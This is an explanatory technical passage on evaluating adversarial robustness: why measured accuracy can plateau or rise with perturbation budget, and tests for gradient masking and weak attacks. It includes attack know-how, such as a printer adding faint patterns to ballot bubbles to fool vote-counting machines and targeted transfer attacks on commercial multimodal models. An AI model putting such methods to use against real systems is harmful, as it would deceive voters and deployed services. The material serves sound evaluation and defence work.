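Let a(s) be the accuracy that remains when a procedure makes a change of size s to every image. An attacker with an allowance of ε who knows these accuracies will pick the most damaging size, which leaves an accuracy of

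min over s ≤ ε of a(s)

As ε grows, this minimum can only fall or stay level, even if a(s) itself rises. Choosing the most damaging size separately for each image lowers accuracy at least as much.

The attacker needs some way to find out which size works best. An attacker who has one attempt and cannot test it on the real system may well use the whole budget and do worse than with half of it. The curve of a(s) describes that attacker correctly, but it is a poor guide to how well an attacker who owns a copy of the system would do.

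An attack may not use its full perturbation budget, so plotting the actual size of its perturbations is useful. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) did this for transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model (the surrogate) and uses it against another (the target). For perturbations of the same size, success was similar regardless of the budget ε.

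### Printed and scanned ballots

Mahmood and colleagues ran a physical ballot experiment as well as the digital ones. In their scenario, a dishonest printing firm adds a faint pattern to blank bubbles so that the counting machine reads them as votes. They altered 500 blank bubbles for each model and perturbation size, using APGD with the margin loss, which avoids the vanishing gradients. They printed the bubbles on an office laser printer, scanned them, removed the printing noise with a denoising network and classified the results. The table shows accuracy for models trained on Gray-C.

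| Model | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, digital | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, printed | 99.4% | 100% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Twins, digital | 100% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins, printed | 100% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 0% |
| SVM, printed | 84.8% | 98.4% | 22.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

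ResNet-20 classified 481 printed bubbles correctly at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 498 at 32/255. The accuracy of Twins varies by a single bubble between 4/255 and 32/255, so "flat" describes it better than "non-monotonic", the term Mahmood and colleagues use for both models.

The paper describes the result as unexpected and notes that its attacks were "unaware" of the noise from printing and scanning. The attacks also used only the classifier's weights and did not account for the denoiser. A laser printer prints grey as patterns of black dots, and the scanned bubbles came out darker and noisier than the originals, so a perturbation that depends on slight differences in grey may be lost.

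This explains why the attacks were weaker on paper. VGG-16, for instance, misread every digital bubble at 16/255 but no printed bubble even at 32/255. The same explanation doesn't account for why ResNet-20 was more accurate at 32/255 than at 16/255. That may be because the denoiser removes a strong pattern more thoroughly than a faint one. To test this, an evaluator could pass the digital images through the denoiser without printing them. If accuracy still rose between 16/255 and 32/255, the printer and scanner would not be needed to explain the reversal.

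The 3.4-point rise could also be due to chance, since two scans of the same bubble will differ. If the 500 results at each size were independent, the rise would be nearly four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. But bubbles on the same sheet share any fault in printing or alignment, so one bad sheet could affect many results. Printing the whole set several times would show how much the results vary.

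The SVM seems to have an even larger reversal, from 84.8% on unaltered bubbles to 98.4% at 4/255, but this may only reflect a change of test images. In their main digital experiments, Mahmood and colleagues attacked only bubbles that the model had classified correctly. The unaltered set here evidently included misclassified bubbles too, because the SVM scored 87.4% on it before printing. If they selected the attacked bubbles for printing in the same way, the fair baseline would be about 97% (84.8/87.4), and most of the rise would disappear.

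A printer allowed perturbations of 32/255 can still print the 16/255 bubbles, so ResNet-20 is no safer against that printer. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the risk, because blank bubbles on a ballot are supposed to look identical and the printer can reuse a single altered bubble everywhere. At 16/255, 19 of the 500 bubbles fooled ResNet-20, and one that reliably fooled it would be enough. The printer could look for such a bubble by running test prints through a similar scanner, and the voluntary US guidelines for voting systems require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks.

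### Transfer to another model

Transfer attacks are also optimised for something other than what is measured. They follow the gradients of a surrogate model, which may point in a direction that has little effect on the target. This often makes the attacks weak, but they do not usually get weaker as the budget grows. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks that cannot inspect their target, found that success clearly rose with budget for every transfer method it tested.

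*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found the same against a much harder target. It tested attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and one adversarially, using 5,000 ImageNet images. The table shows success rates for three of the eleven attacks it ran at several budgets. TREMBA also queries the target, so it isn't purely a transfer attack.

| Attack | Target's training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
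|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Ordinary | 57.8% | 77.3% | 88.8% |
| MI-FGSM | Adversarial | 1.5% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| LGV | Ordinary | 90.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| LGV | Adversarial | 1.3% | 5.3% | 15.2% |
| TREMBA | Ordinary | 89.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| TREMBA | Adversarial | 3.6% | 9.5% | 32.7% |

All eleven attacks succeeded more often at each larger budget against both targets. Djilani and colleagues conclude that a much larger budget does not collapse the robustness of adversarially trained models. That holds for these attacks, but true robust accuracy is far lower than the accuracy measured with them. In a separate comparison on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, LGV succeeded on 15.5% of images at 16/255, while AutoAttack, which could inspect the model, succeeded on 43.8% at only 4/255. LGV therefore missed errors on at least 28% of the images at the larger budget.

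Improving a perturbation's direction can raise an attack's success rate more than increasing its size. Against Swin-L, a large adversarially trained transformer, the GHOST attack succeeded on 0.5% of images at a budget of 4/255 and 3.6% at 16/255. When Djilani and colleagues kept the budget at 4/255 but computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained surrogate, GHOST succeeded on 8.2%.

A possible exception comes from malware detection. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), the attacker computed perturbations on a neural network and used them against a random forest. FGSM's success rate was highest at ε = 0.15 (52.89%), and PGD's at ε = 0.20 (45.19%). The paper describes both rates as increasing with ε, but it also compares the two attacks at every budget, so FGSM was evidently tested at 0.20 too and did no better there than at 0.15.

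A larger perturbation could easily work less well against a random forest. Suppose the forest classifies a malicious file as harmless only if some feature is between 0.30 and 0.38, and the feature starts at 0.20. Increasing it by 0.15 brings it to 0.35, and the file evades detection. Increasing it by 0.20 brings it to 0.40, which is above the range, so the file is still detected. The surrogate's gradient shows which way to move the feature, but not where the target's upper threshold is.

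Most transfer studies would miss a decline at very large budgets because they test smaller ones. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that researchers used to test at 16/255 but have moved to 8/255 and even 4/255, because 16/255 is now relatively easy for strong attacks.

### Detectors that reject strong perturbations

Some systems put a detector in front of the classifier to reject inputs that look tampered with. The attacker then has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. A larger perturbation may be more likely to fool the classifier but also more likely to be detected.

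The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 images that a system classifies correctly and accepts when they are unaltered. An attacked image counts as an error only if the classifier mislabels it and the detector accepts it.

| Size | Fool the classifier | Of these, rejected | Errors let through | Accuracy at exactly this size | Accuracy if the attacker picks the best size up to this limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
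| 4/255 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 70% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 600 | 60 | 540 | 46% | 46% |
| 16/255 | 900 | 450 | 450 | 55% | 46% |
| 32/255 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% | 46% |

The fifth column rises from 46% to 95%, and its numbers are correct. A change of 32/255 always fools the classifier but nearly always triggers the detector. An attacker allowed up to 32/255 would therefore use 8/255, as the last column shows, so the larger allowance would not make the system any safer.

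The attacker can do better by choosing a perturbation size for each image. Suppose that every image that gets through at 4/255 also gets through at 8/255, and that 150 images get through only at 16/255. With a budget of 16/255, the attacker then causes 540 + 150 = 690 errors, and accuracy falls to 31%. An attacker who can inspect the detector could also include it in the loss and search for perturbations that fool both the classifier and the detector.

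The evaluator must also report how many unaltered images the detector rejects. If every rejection counts as a success, a detector that rejects everything gives the system 100% accuracy at every perturbation size. A separate score for the detector isn't enough to work out the system's accuracy, because the images the detector catches may not be the ones that fool the classifier.

### When success requires a particular output

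In a targeted attack, a large change can cause an error and still fail, because it is the wrong error. Suppose that brightening a one-pixel image by t gives these logits:

cat = 2, dog = 10t, fox = 30t − 6

The image shows a cat, and the attacker wants the model to answer "dog".

| Change t | Cat | Dog | Fox | Prediction | Any error? | Target reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 1 | −3 | Cat | No | No |
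| 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Dog | Yes | Yes |
| 0.40 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Fox | Yes | No |

The model answers "dog" only for changes between 0.2 and 0.3. All three logits are linear here, so even on a linear model, a targeted attack can succeed at one perturbation size and fail at a larger one. In the section on one-step attacks, by contrast, an image could return to its correct class only if some logit was nonlinear. As before, an attacker with a budget of 0.40 can choose a change of 0.25.

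*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) found a small decline in a poisoning attack, which alters a model's training images instead of the image it later classifies. The attacker wants the trained model to put one chosen image in one chosen class. With five altered training images, the success rate was 4.5%, 33.0%, 40.4%, 42.5% and 39.7% as the perturbation budget increased.

The attack minimises a loss that measures how closely the altered images surround the chosen image in the network's internal features. This loss stopped improving once ε exceeded 0.05, so larger budgets could do little to strengthen the attack. The paper describes their effect as negligible, which is fair for a drop of 2.8 points. A low loss also does not guarantee that the attack succeeds, because the chosen image may stay close to its own class after training.

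Even under a strict criterion, attack success can keep rising with the perturbation budget across the usual range. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), average targeted success against three commercial models that read images and text rose from 4.0% at 4/255 to 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255.

### When the image changes class

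A large perturbation can change what an image shows, as with the traffic signs discussed earlier, and standard scoring then counts a prediction of the new class as an error. *BlackboxBench* gives an example in which the perturbation took on increasingly obvious features of ImageNet's "bubble" class as the budget grew, until those features dominated the original object.

A model can also make the opposite error and keep its original answer when the perturbation has changed the correct one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) calls images that cause this error invariance-based adversarial examples. If someone turns a 3 into a 5 within the budget and the model still answers "3", standard scoring counts this as robustness.

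They wrote a program to make such images from MNIST digits. It looked for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

| How the digits were altered | New class at ε = 0.3 | New class at ε = 0.4 |
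|---|---|---|
| By program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

One model tested had a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of the MNIST test images, no change within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On 100 digits that a program had altered within that budget, the model scored 96% against the original labels but only 63% against the labels people gave. On digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

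The proof is correct, so no stronger attack could push the model's true accuracy at 0.4 below 87%, as long as the original labels count as correct. A curve that stays this high up to 0.4 is therefore genuine, but it is high partly because the model ignores changes that people can see. Tramèr and colleagues also trained models at increasing budgets, and those trained at larger budgets agreed less often with people on the altered digits.

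Scoring models against human labels can also make a larger perturbation less effective. On the digits that the program successfully altered, an undefended model agreed with people 33% of the time at ε = 0.3 and 51% at ε = 0.4. The other five models in the comparison also agreed with people more often at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the model is less likely to change its answer when a smaller change gives the digit a new class, so the smaller change is the stronger attack of this type.

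These percentages cover only the digits whose class changed, about 21 of 100 at ε = 0.3 and 37 of 100 at ε = 0.4. The undefended model therefore disagreed with people on about 14 digits at 0.3 and 18 at 0.4, so the larger perturbation produced more disagreements even though the model's accuracy on the successfully altered digits rose. The program also always used the full budget, so these results apply only to those two exact sizes. An attacker allowed any perturbation up to 0.4 could use both sets of digits.

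Colour photographs may have the same problem at much smaller budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 could gradually turn one class into another. Shaeiri and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 models at 32/255, so some of the predictions they counted as errors at that budget may have been reasonable descriptions of the altered images.

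## How to find which explanation applies

A series of tests can narrow down the cause of a flat or rising accuracy curve. The evaluator should check the scoring first, because a mistake there makes every later result meaningless. The tests should be run at the budget where the curve looks wrong, usually the largest, and the result kept for every image, because averages can hide individual misses.

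### Tests that need no new attack

The first thing to check is the scoring. The model's original mistakes should count as errors, the test images should be the same at every budget, and the horizontal axis should show the maximum perturbation allowed, with every altered image within that limit after clipping. A fault in any of these supports the explanation that the question being tested changed, but it doesn't rule out the others, since a badly scored attack can also be weak.

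Specialists make such mistakes too. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct the first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Their attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations grew to ten times the permitted size. The corrected PGD attack saves its altered images to disk, and a separate script tests them against the original defence and data.

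According to *Indicators of Attack Failure*, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no perturbation that causes an error. If an evaluator then tests a different model on AutoAttack's output, some of the images may be unperturbed.

Next, the evaluator counts every error found at a smaller budget as an error at all larger budgets. If this lowers accuracy at a larger budget, the attack failed there on some inputs. Saturation then cannot explain the original height of the curve, but any kind of attack failure still could. If accuracy stays the same, the test does not rule out any explanation.

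At budgets of 0.5 and above, the grey-picture test can also prove that an attack failed, though it doesn't identify the cause. *Indicators of Attack Failure* reports an MNIST network that kept 99% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy at a budget of 0.5, where a grey picture alone should reduce accuracy to roughly 10%.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Two of them concern the perturbation budget: an attack with no budget limit succeeds on fewer than 100% of images, or a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. Either sign is a good reason to start testing, but neither is specific to obfuscated gradients, because PGD with too few steps can produce both on a model with usable gradients.

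### Gradients, losses and steps

For each image that survived, the evaluator then computes the gradient at the start of the search and counts how many of these gradients are exactly zero. Zero gradients are evidence of vanishing gradients, but they don't rule out saturation, because a model that ignores its input also has zero gradients. Even if none are zero, other kinds of masking are possible, since a large gradient can still point in the wrong direction.

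Changing the loss separates the first two cases. A margin loss restores a gradient that vanished because the network was certain of its prediction, but the gradient stays at zero if the logits don't depend on the image. On the MNIST network above, switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy from 99% to 0%. But on a defence that detects tampering, APGD left 3% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR, so the evaluator should try several losses and count every error that any of them finds. A fall in accuracy supports masking under the old loss, although failed search is still possible because cross-entropy can mislead an attack even when its gradients are good.

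If the curve came from FGSM, the evaluator should now rerun the test with PGD. A large fall in accuracy means that FGSM's single step was too weak, and checkpoints saved during training can show whether training caused this. If the curve came from PGD, the evaluator should double the number of steps, then try smaller and larger step sizes. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255, but they also cite a case that needed a million steps. A fall in accuracy supports failed search as the explanation, although gradient masking remains possible because noisy gradients also slow an attack.

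The next check is to rerun the attack from several random starting points. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well. If the restarts lower the measured accuracy, the attack was getting stuck from some starting points and not others. This could happen because the loss surface is hard to search but still has useful gradients, or because its gradients are masked.

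### Attacks that don't use the model's gradient

Random search is the simplest of these. If errors make up a share p of the perturbation set, n random samples all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 samples, the minimum that Carlini and colleagues suggest, the search will probably find an error if errors fill a thousandth of the set, but has a 99% chance of missing them all if they fill only a millionth. If random search finds an error that PGD missed, that is therefore strong evidence against PGD, but a search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that PGD works.

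Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs to guide their search. Some estimate the gradient by comparing the loss at nearby points. Square, which is part of AutoAttack, makes random changes and keeps the useful ones. Gradient-free attacks should normally do worse than attacks that use the true gradient. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) found this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where PGD left 42% accuracy with true gradients and 53% with estimated ones. If a gradient-free attack does better, masking is the most likely explanation, although PGD could also do worse because it is badly configured.

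A failed gradient-free attack is weak evidence of robustness, particularly if the model is randomized. Boytsov and colleagues combined three ordinary networks and picked one at random for each query. PGD reduced accuracy to 2%, while Square, a gradient-free attack, left it at 76%.

The last test is a transfer attack from a substitute as similar to the model as possible, such as the same network without its defence. If this attack succeeds where the direct attack failed, that is evidence of gradient masking, but a failure doesn't rule masking out because the substitute may have been too different. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image, because PGD can have a higher average success rate and still miss errors that a weaker attack finds.

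The table shows what each explanation would usually produce on its own. "Falls" means that measured accuracy falls at the budget under test.

| Explanation | Scoring check | Errors reused | Grey picture | Zero gradients | Other losses | More steps and starts | Random, gradient-free and transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | No fault | No change | Within limit | Only if the model ignores its input | No change | No change | No change |
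| One-step attack | No fault | Falls if FGSM overshot | May exceed limit | Rare | Small change | Falls a lot | Often falls |
| Training effects | Accuracy may exceed clean accuracy | Falls if the curve dipped earlier | May exceed limit | Rare | Small change | Falls a lot | Often falls |
| Gradient masking | No fault | Falls if there was a reversal | May exceed limit | Yes, if gradients vanished | Falls if gradients vanished | May fall | Often falls a lot |
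| Failed search | May reveal discarded errors | Falls if there was a reversal | May exceed limit | Rare | May fall | Falls | May fall |
| Changed question | Fault | Falls if the axis showed exact sizes | May exceed limit | Rare | No change | No change | No change |

If no test lowers the accuracy, saturation becomes more plausible, but the evaluator hasn't proved it.

### Six indicators of attack failure

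*Indicators of Attack Failure* turns several of these tests into automatic checks. It separates loss-landscape failures, caused by the model and the chosen loss, from attack-optimisation failures, caused by how the attack runs. It covers six failures, each with a binary indicator computed per image.

| Category | Failure | The indicator fires if | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss landscape | Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Use a smooth approximation |
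| Loss landscape | Stochastic gradients | The loss varies by at least 10% very close to the image | Average over random draws |
| Attack optimisation | Implementation error | The final image doesn't fool the model but an earlier one did | Keep the best image |
| Attack optimisation | Non-converging attack | The last ten steps made at least 1% of the total progress | Change the steps or step size |
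| Attack optimisation | Non-adaptive attack | The image fools a substitute but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| Attack optimisation | Unreachable misclassification | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The check for stochastic gradients compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses Lᵢ at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001:

V = the smaller of 1 and the average of |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|

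The convergence check follows the best loss found so far, for an attack that tries to make its loss as low as possible:

D = (best loss ten steps before the end − best loss at the end) / (best loss at the start − best loss at the end)

If the best loss falls from 5 to 1 over the run and was 1.2 ten steps before the end, D is 0.2/4, or 5%, and the indicator fires. For a ten-step attack that makes any progress, D is always 100%, because the last ten steps are the whole run.

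An evaluator first runs the two loss-landscape checks on a few images (ten in the study), because a full attack would be pointless if either check found a problem. After the attack, the evaluator checks for discarded errors, poor convergence and failed transfer, fixes any problems and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails, the evaluator runs it on a few images without a perturbation budget to see whether it can find any errors.

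The study covered 18 models in image recognition, malware detection and speech. Seven image defences had accuracies of 32% to 95% under the original attacks. At least one indicator fired for each defence, and the repaired attacks lowered accuracy to between 0% and 9%. No indicator fired for an ordinary image network, an adversarially trained one, a linear malware detector or a speech network.

These results show that the indicators can catch serious mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of how often the indicators raise false alarms. Six of the seven image defences were already known to have flawed evaluations, and the researchers set two thresholds using the same models. The indicators also fired for six published robust models, but only because unlimited attacks failed, which is weak evidence about the accuracy measured at 8/255.

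Each indicator is computed at a single budget, so an evaluator should compute them at both ends of the range where accuracy loss levels off or shrinks. The indicators can also fail to detect that an attack has stopped making progress. For example, the one-pixel attack that bounced between two points at a budget of 0.32 made all its progress in its first step, so after 30 steps D would be zero and the attack would appear to have converged.

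### What proofs and smallest distances add

Exact verifiers can prove that a plateau is real. One kind splits a ReLU network into cases by which units are on, then solves a linear problem in each case. In the one-pixel example where FGSM overshot the error, the network has a single ReLU unit, which turns on when the pixel brightens by an amount t greater than 0.2. At a budget of 0.05, the unit stays off and the margin, 1 − 10t, never drops below 0.5, so no error exists. At a budget of 0.4, the case with the unit off includes t = 0.2, where the margin is −1, so the verifier finds the error that FGSM missed.

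Thirty undecided units would give up to 2³⁰ cases, about a billion. Verifiers can skip many of them, but Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that even modestly sized networks were often too large to verify. They also point out that a proof covers only the images examined. Exact verification can still work for small models, such as the MNIST network where Lee and Chandrakasan could compare PGD's result with the exact accuracy.

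Even if a verifier runs out of time on some images, the share it has proved robust is a lower limit on true accuracy, and the attack gives an upper limit. Checking a plateau only requires running the verifier at the plateau's largest budget, because an image that is robust at one budget is also robust at every smaller one. If measured accuracy is 40% at 16/255 and the verifier proves 40% of the images robust at 32/255, true accuracy is 40% at every budget between them.

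Smallest-distance attacks take less compute but prove much less. Their accuracy curve cannot rise as the budget grows, but the distances they find may be far too large. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Brendel and colleagues found a median ℓ2 distance of 3.24 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, even after trying up to 96 settings, and 1.15 with their own boundary attack. At a budget of 2, the Carlini–Wagner curve would therefore still be above 50%, although true accuracy is at most 50%.

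A one-step attack can even find more errors than a smallest-distance attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the training method TRADES, reports tests of a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Accuracy was 61.06% under FGSM, the one-step attack, and 81.55% under DeepFool, the smallest-distance attack, so DeepFool missed errors on at least 20% of the images. DeepFool minimised ℓ2 distance, which may explain much of its poor result under an ℓ∞ limit. An evaluator can guard against such misses by running a fixed-budget attack at two or three budgets and lowering the curve wherever that attack finds more errors.

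### Falling curves that were wrong

Suppose true accuracy is 20% at 8/255, 5% at 16/255 and 0% at 128/255. If an attack fails to find existing adversarial examples for 40%, 30% and 0% of the images at those budgets, measured accuracy will be 60%, 35% and 0%. The measured curve falls to zero even though it is 40 points too high at 8/255, the budget most papers report.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the defence that Zhang and colleagues attacked, had seemed to pass a test at large budgets. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation, aimed at a class such as "cat", produced recognisable features of a cat, which suggested that the gradients were useful. The defence adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and takes predictions from several layers of a network. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which keeps the third-highest adjusted score for each class.

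The table shows average accuracy at 8/255 over ten runs on 100 images. The rows from "PGD" to "more steps" add one change at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
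| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single improvement to the attack came from leaving CrossMax out while computing the perturbation, which is good evidence that CrossMax masked the gradients. Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack by replacing the network's last layer with one that guarantees an error close to every test image. The attack found this error only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the 62% figure. This test is useful for any model too large to verify.

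Boytsov and colleagues produced a falling curve from a model with almost no robustness. They put a small denoising network in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained only the denoiser, for at most one epoch. At 8/255, accuracy was 88% under PGD, 1% under Square and 0% when PGD ignored the denoiser while computing gradients. The denoiser was fully differentiable and had a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients pass through, so a defense can have both properties and still mask gradients.

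Measured accuracy for such models fell slowly as the budget grew and was still above zero at ε = 1, where true accuracy must be zero. A plot that stopped at a smaller budget might have looked normal.

The random seed used in training can also make an evaluation unreliable. TRADES is a training method that penalises differences between a model's predictions for the original and altered images. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compares two CIFAR-100 networks trained this way with identical settings but different seeds. Under ten-step PGD, the first had 24.4% accuracy and the second 28.7%. Under AutoAttack, the first had 20.3% and the second 10.4%, so the network that looked better under PGD was only about half as robust. The Square attack alone reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%.

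Li and colleagues called a network unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square. With the default settings, seven of ten training runs produced unstable networks. None did with the batch size doubled, and all ten did with the weight of the robustness penalty cut to a third.

They also tracked the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much further an attack could raise the loss. If g is the gradient at the attacked image x′, then for an ℓ∞ budget without clipping

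FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

FOSC is zero once every pixel has moved by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. In an unstable run, FOSC changed sharply while accuracy under PGD fluctuated only slightly. Li and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of little gradient masking, but this fails when gradients vanish, because a zero gradient also makes FOSC zero and an attack that never moved then appears to have converged perfectly.

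The same questions apply to more recent defences. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) place a randomised set of small filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and train them so that their gradients differ from one another. They report 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, but the attacker in that test did not know about the filters. They also argue that the defence avoids false robustness because it is fully differentiable, but the denoiser was fully differentiable too.

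Guesmi and Shafique also report good results against attacks that average gradients over the filters. These results matter more, because the paper's theorem only limits how well a perturbation computed through one filter works on the others, and doesn't cover perturbations computed through all of them. An evaluator would want to know whether the averaged attacks had converged and whether they succeed when the randomness is fixed.

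### One curve from start to verdict

Suppose a deterministic model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, with 100 images in each of ten classes. An evaluator attacks it using PGD with cross-entropy, one random start and 20 steps of 2/255. Accuracy is 52% at 8/255, 47% at 16/255, 58% at 32/255 and 61% at 128/255. The evaluator works through the tests at 32/255, keeping every error found along the way:

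| Change to the evaluation | Images still correct at 32/255 |
|---|---|
| None | 580 |
| Count the model's original mistakes as errors | 560 |
| Reuse errors from smaller budgets | 430 |
| Add a margin loss | 260 |
| Use 200 steps instead of 20 | 150 |
| Halve the step size and double the steps | 145 |
| Use ten starts, including the original image | 138 |
| Add random, gradient-free and transfer attacks | 135 |

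After the first two corrections, the curve is 51.5%, 45%, 43% and 42.5%, with no reversal. The apparent saturation can't be real at 128/255, because that budget is large enough to turn any image into a grey picture, which the model classifies as a frog. The model can therefore be robust on at most the 100 frog images, far fewer than the 425 that 42.5% implies. Saturation is still possible at 32/255, which is too small to turn most images grey.

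Of the 430 images that survive there, 180 have a gradient of exactly zero at the start of the search. Searching with the margin loss finds errors on 170 images, and 165 of them are in the zero-gradient group, which is strong evidence of vanishing gradients. The extra steps then find another 110 errors, which makes sense because 20 steps could move a pixel by only 40/255 of the permitted 64/255.

The 130 errors recovered from smaller budgets are still unexplained. The evaluator runs the repaired attack on those images at 32/255, without reusing any results from smaller budgets, and it fools the model on 128 of them. The same two faults therefore explain nearly all of the reversal. The number of images affected by each fault is less certain, because a longer search with the old loss might also have worked on some of the images where the margin loss succeeded.

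Repeating the repaired attack at every budget gives accuracies of 48%, 33%, 13.5% and 0%. Vanishing gradients and too few steps therefore caused both the reversal and the apparent plateau. The model is too large to verify, so the 13.5% at 32/255 is only an upper limit on its true accuracy.
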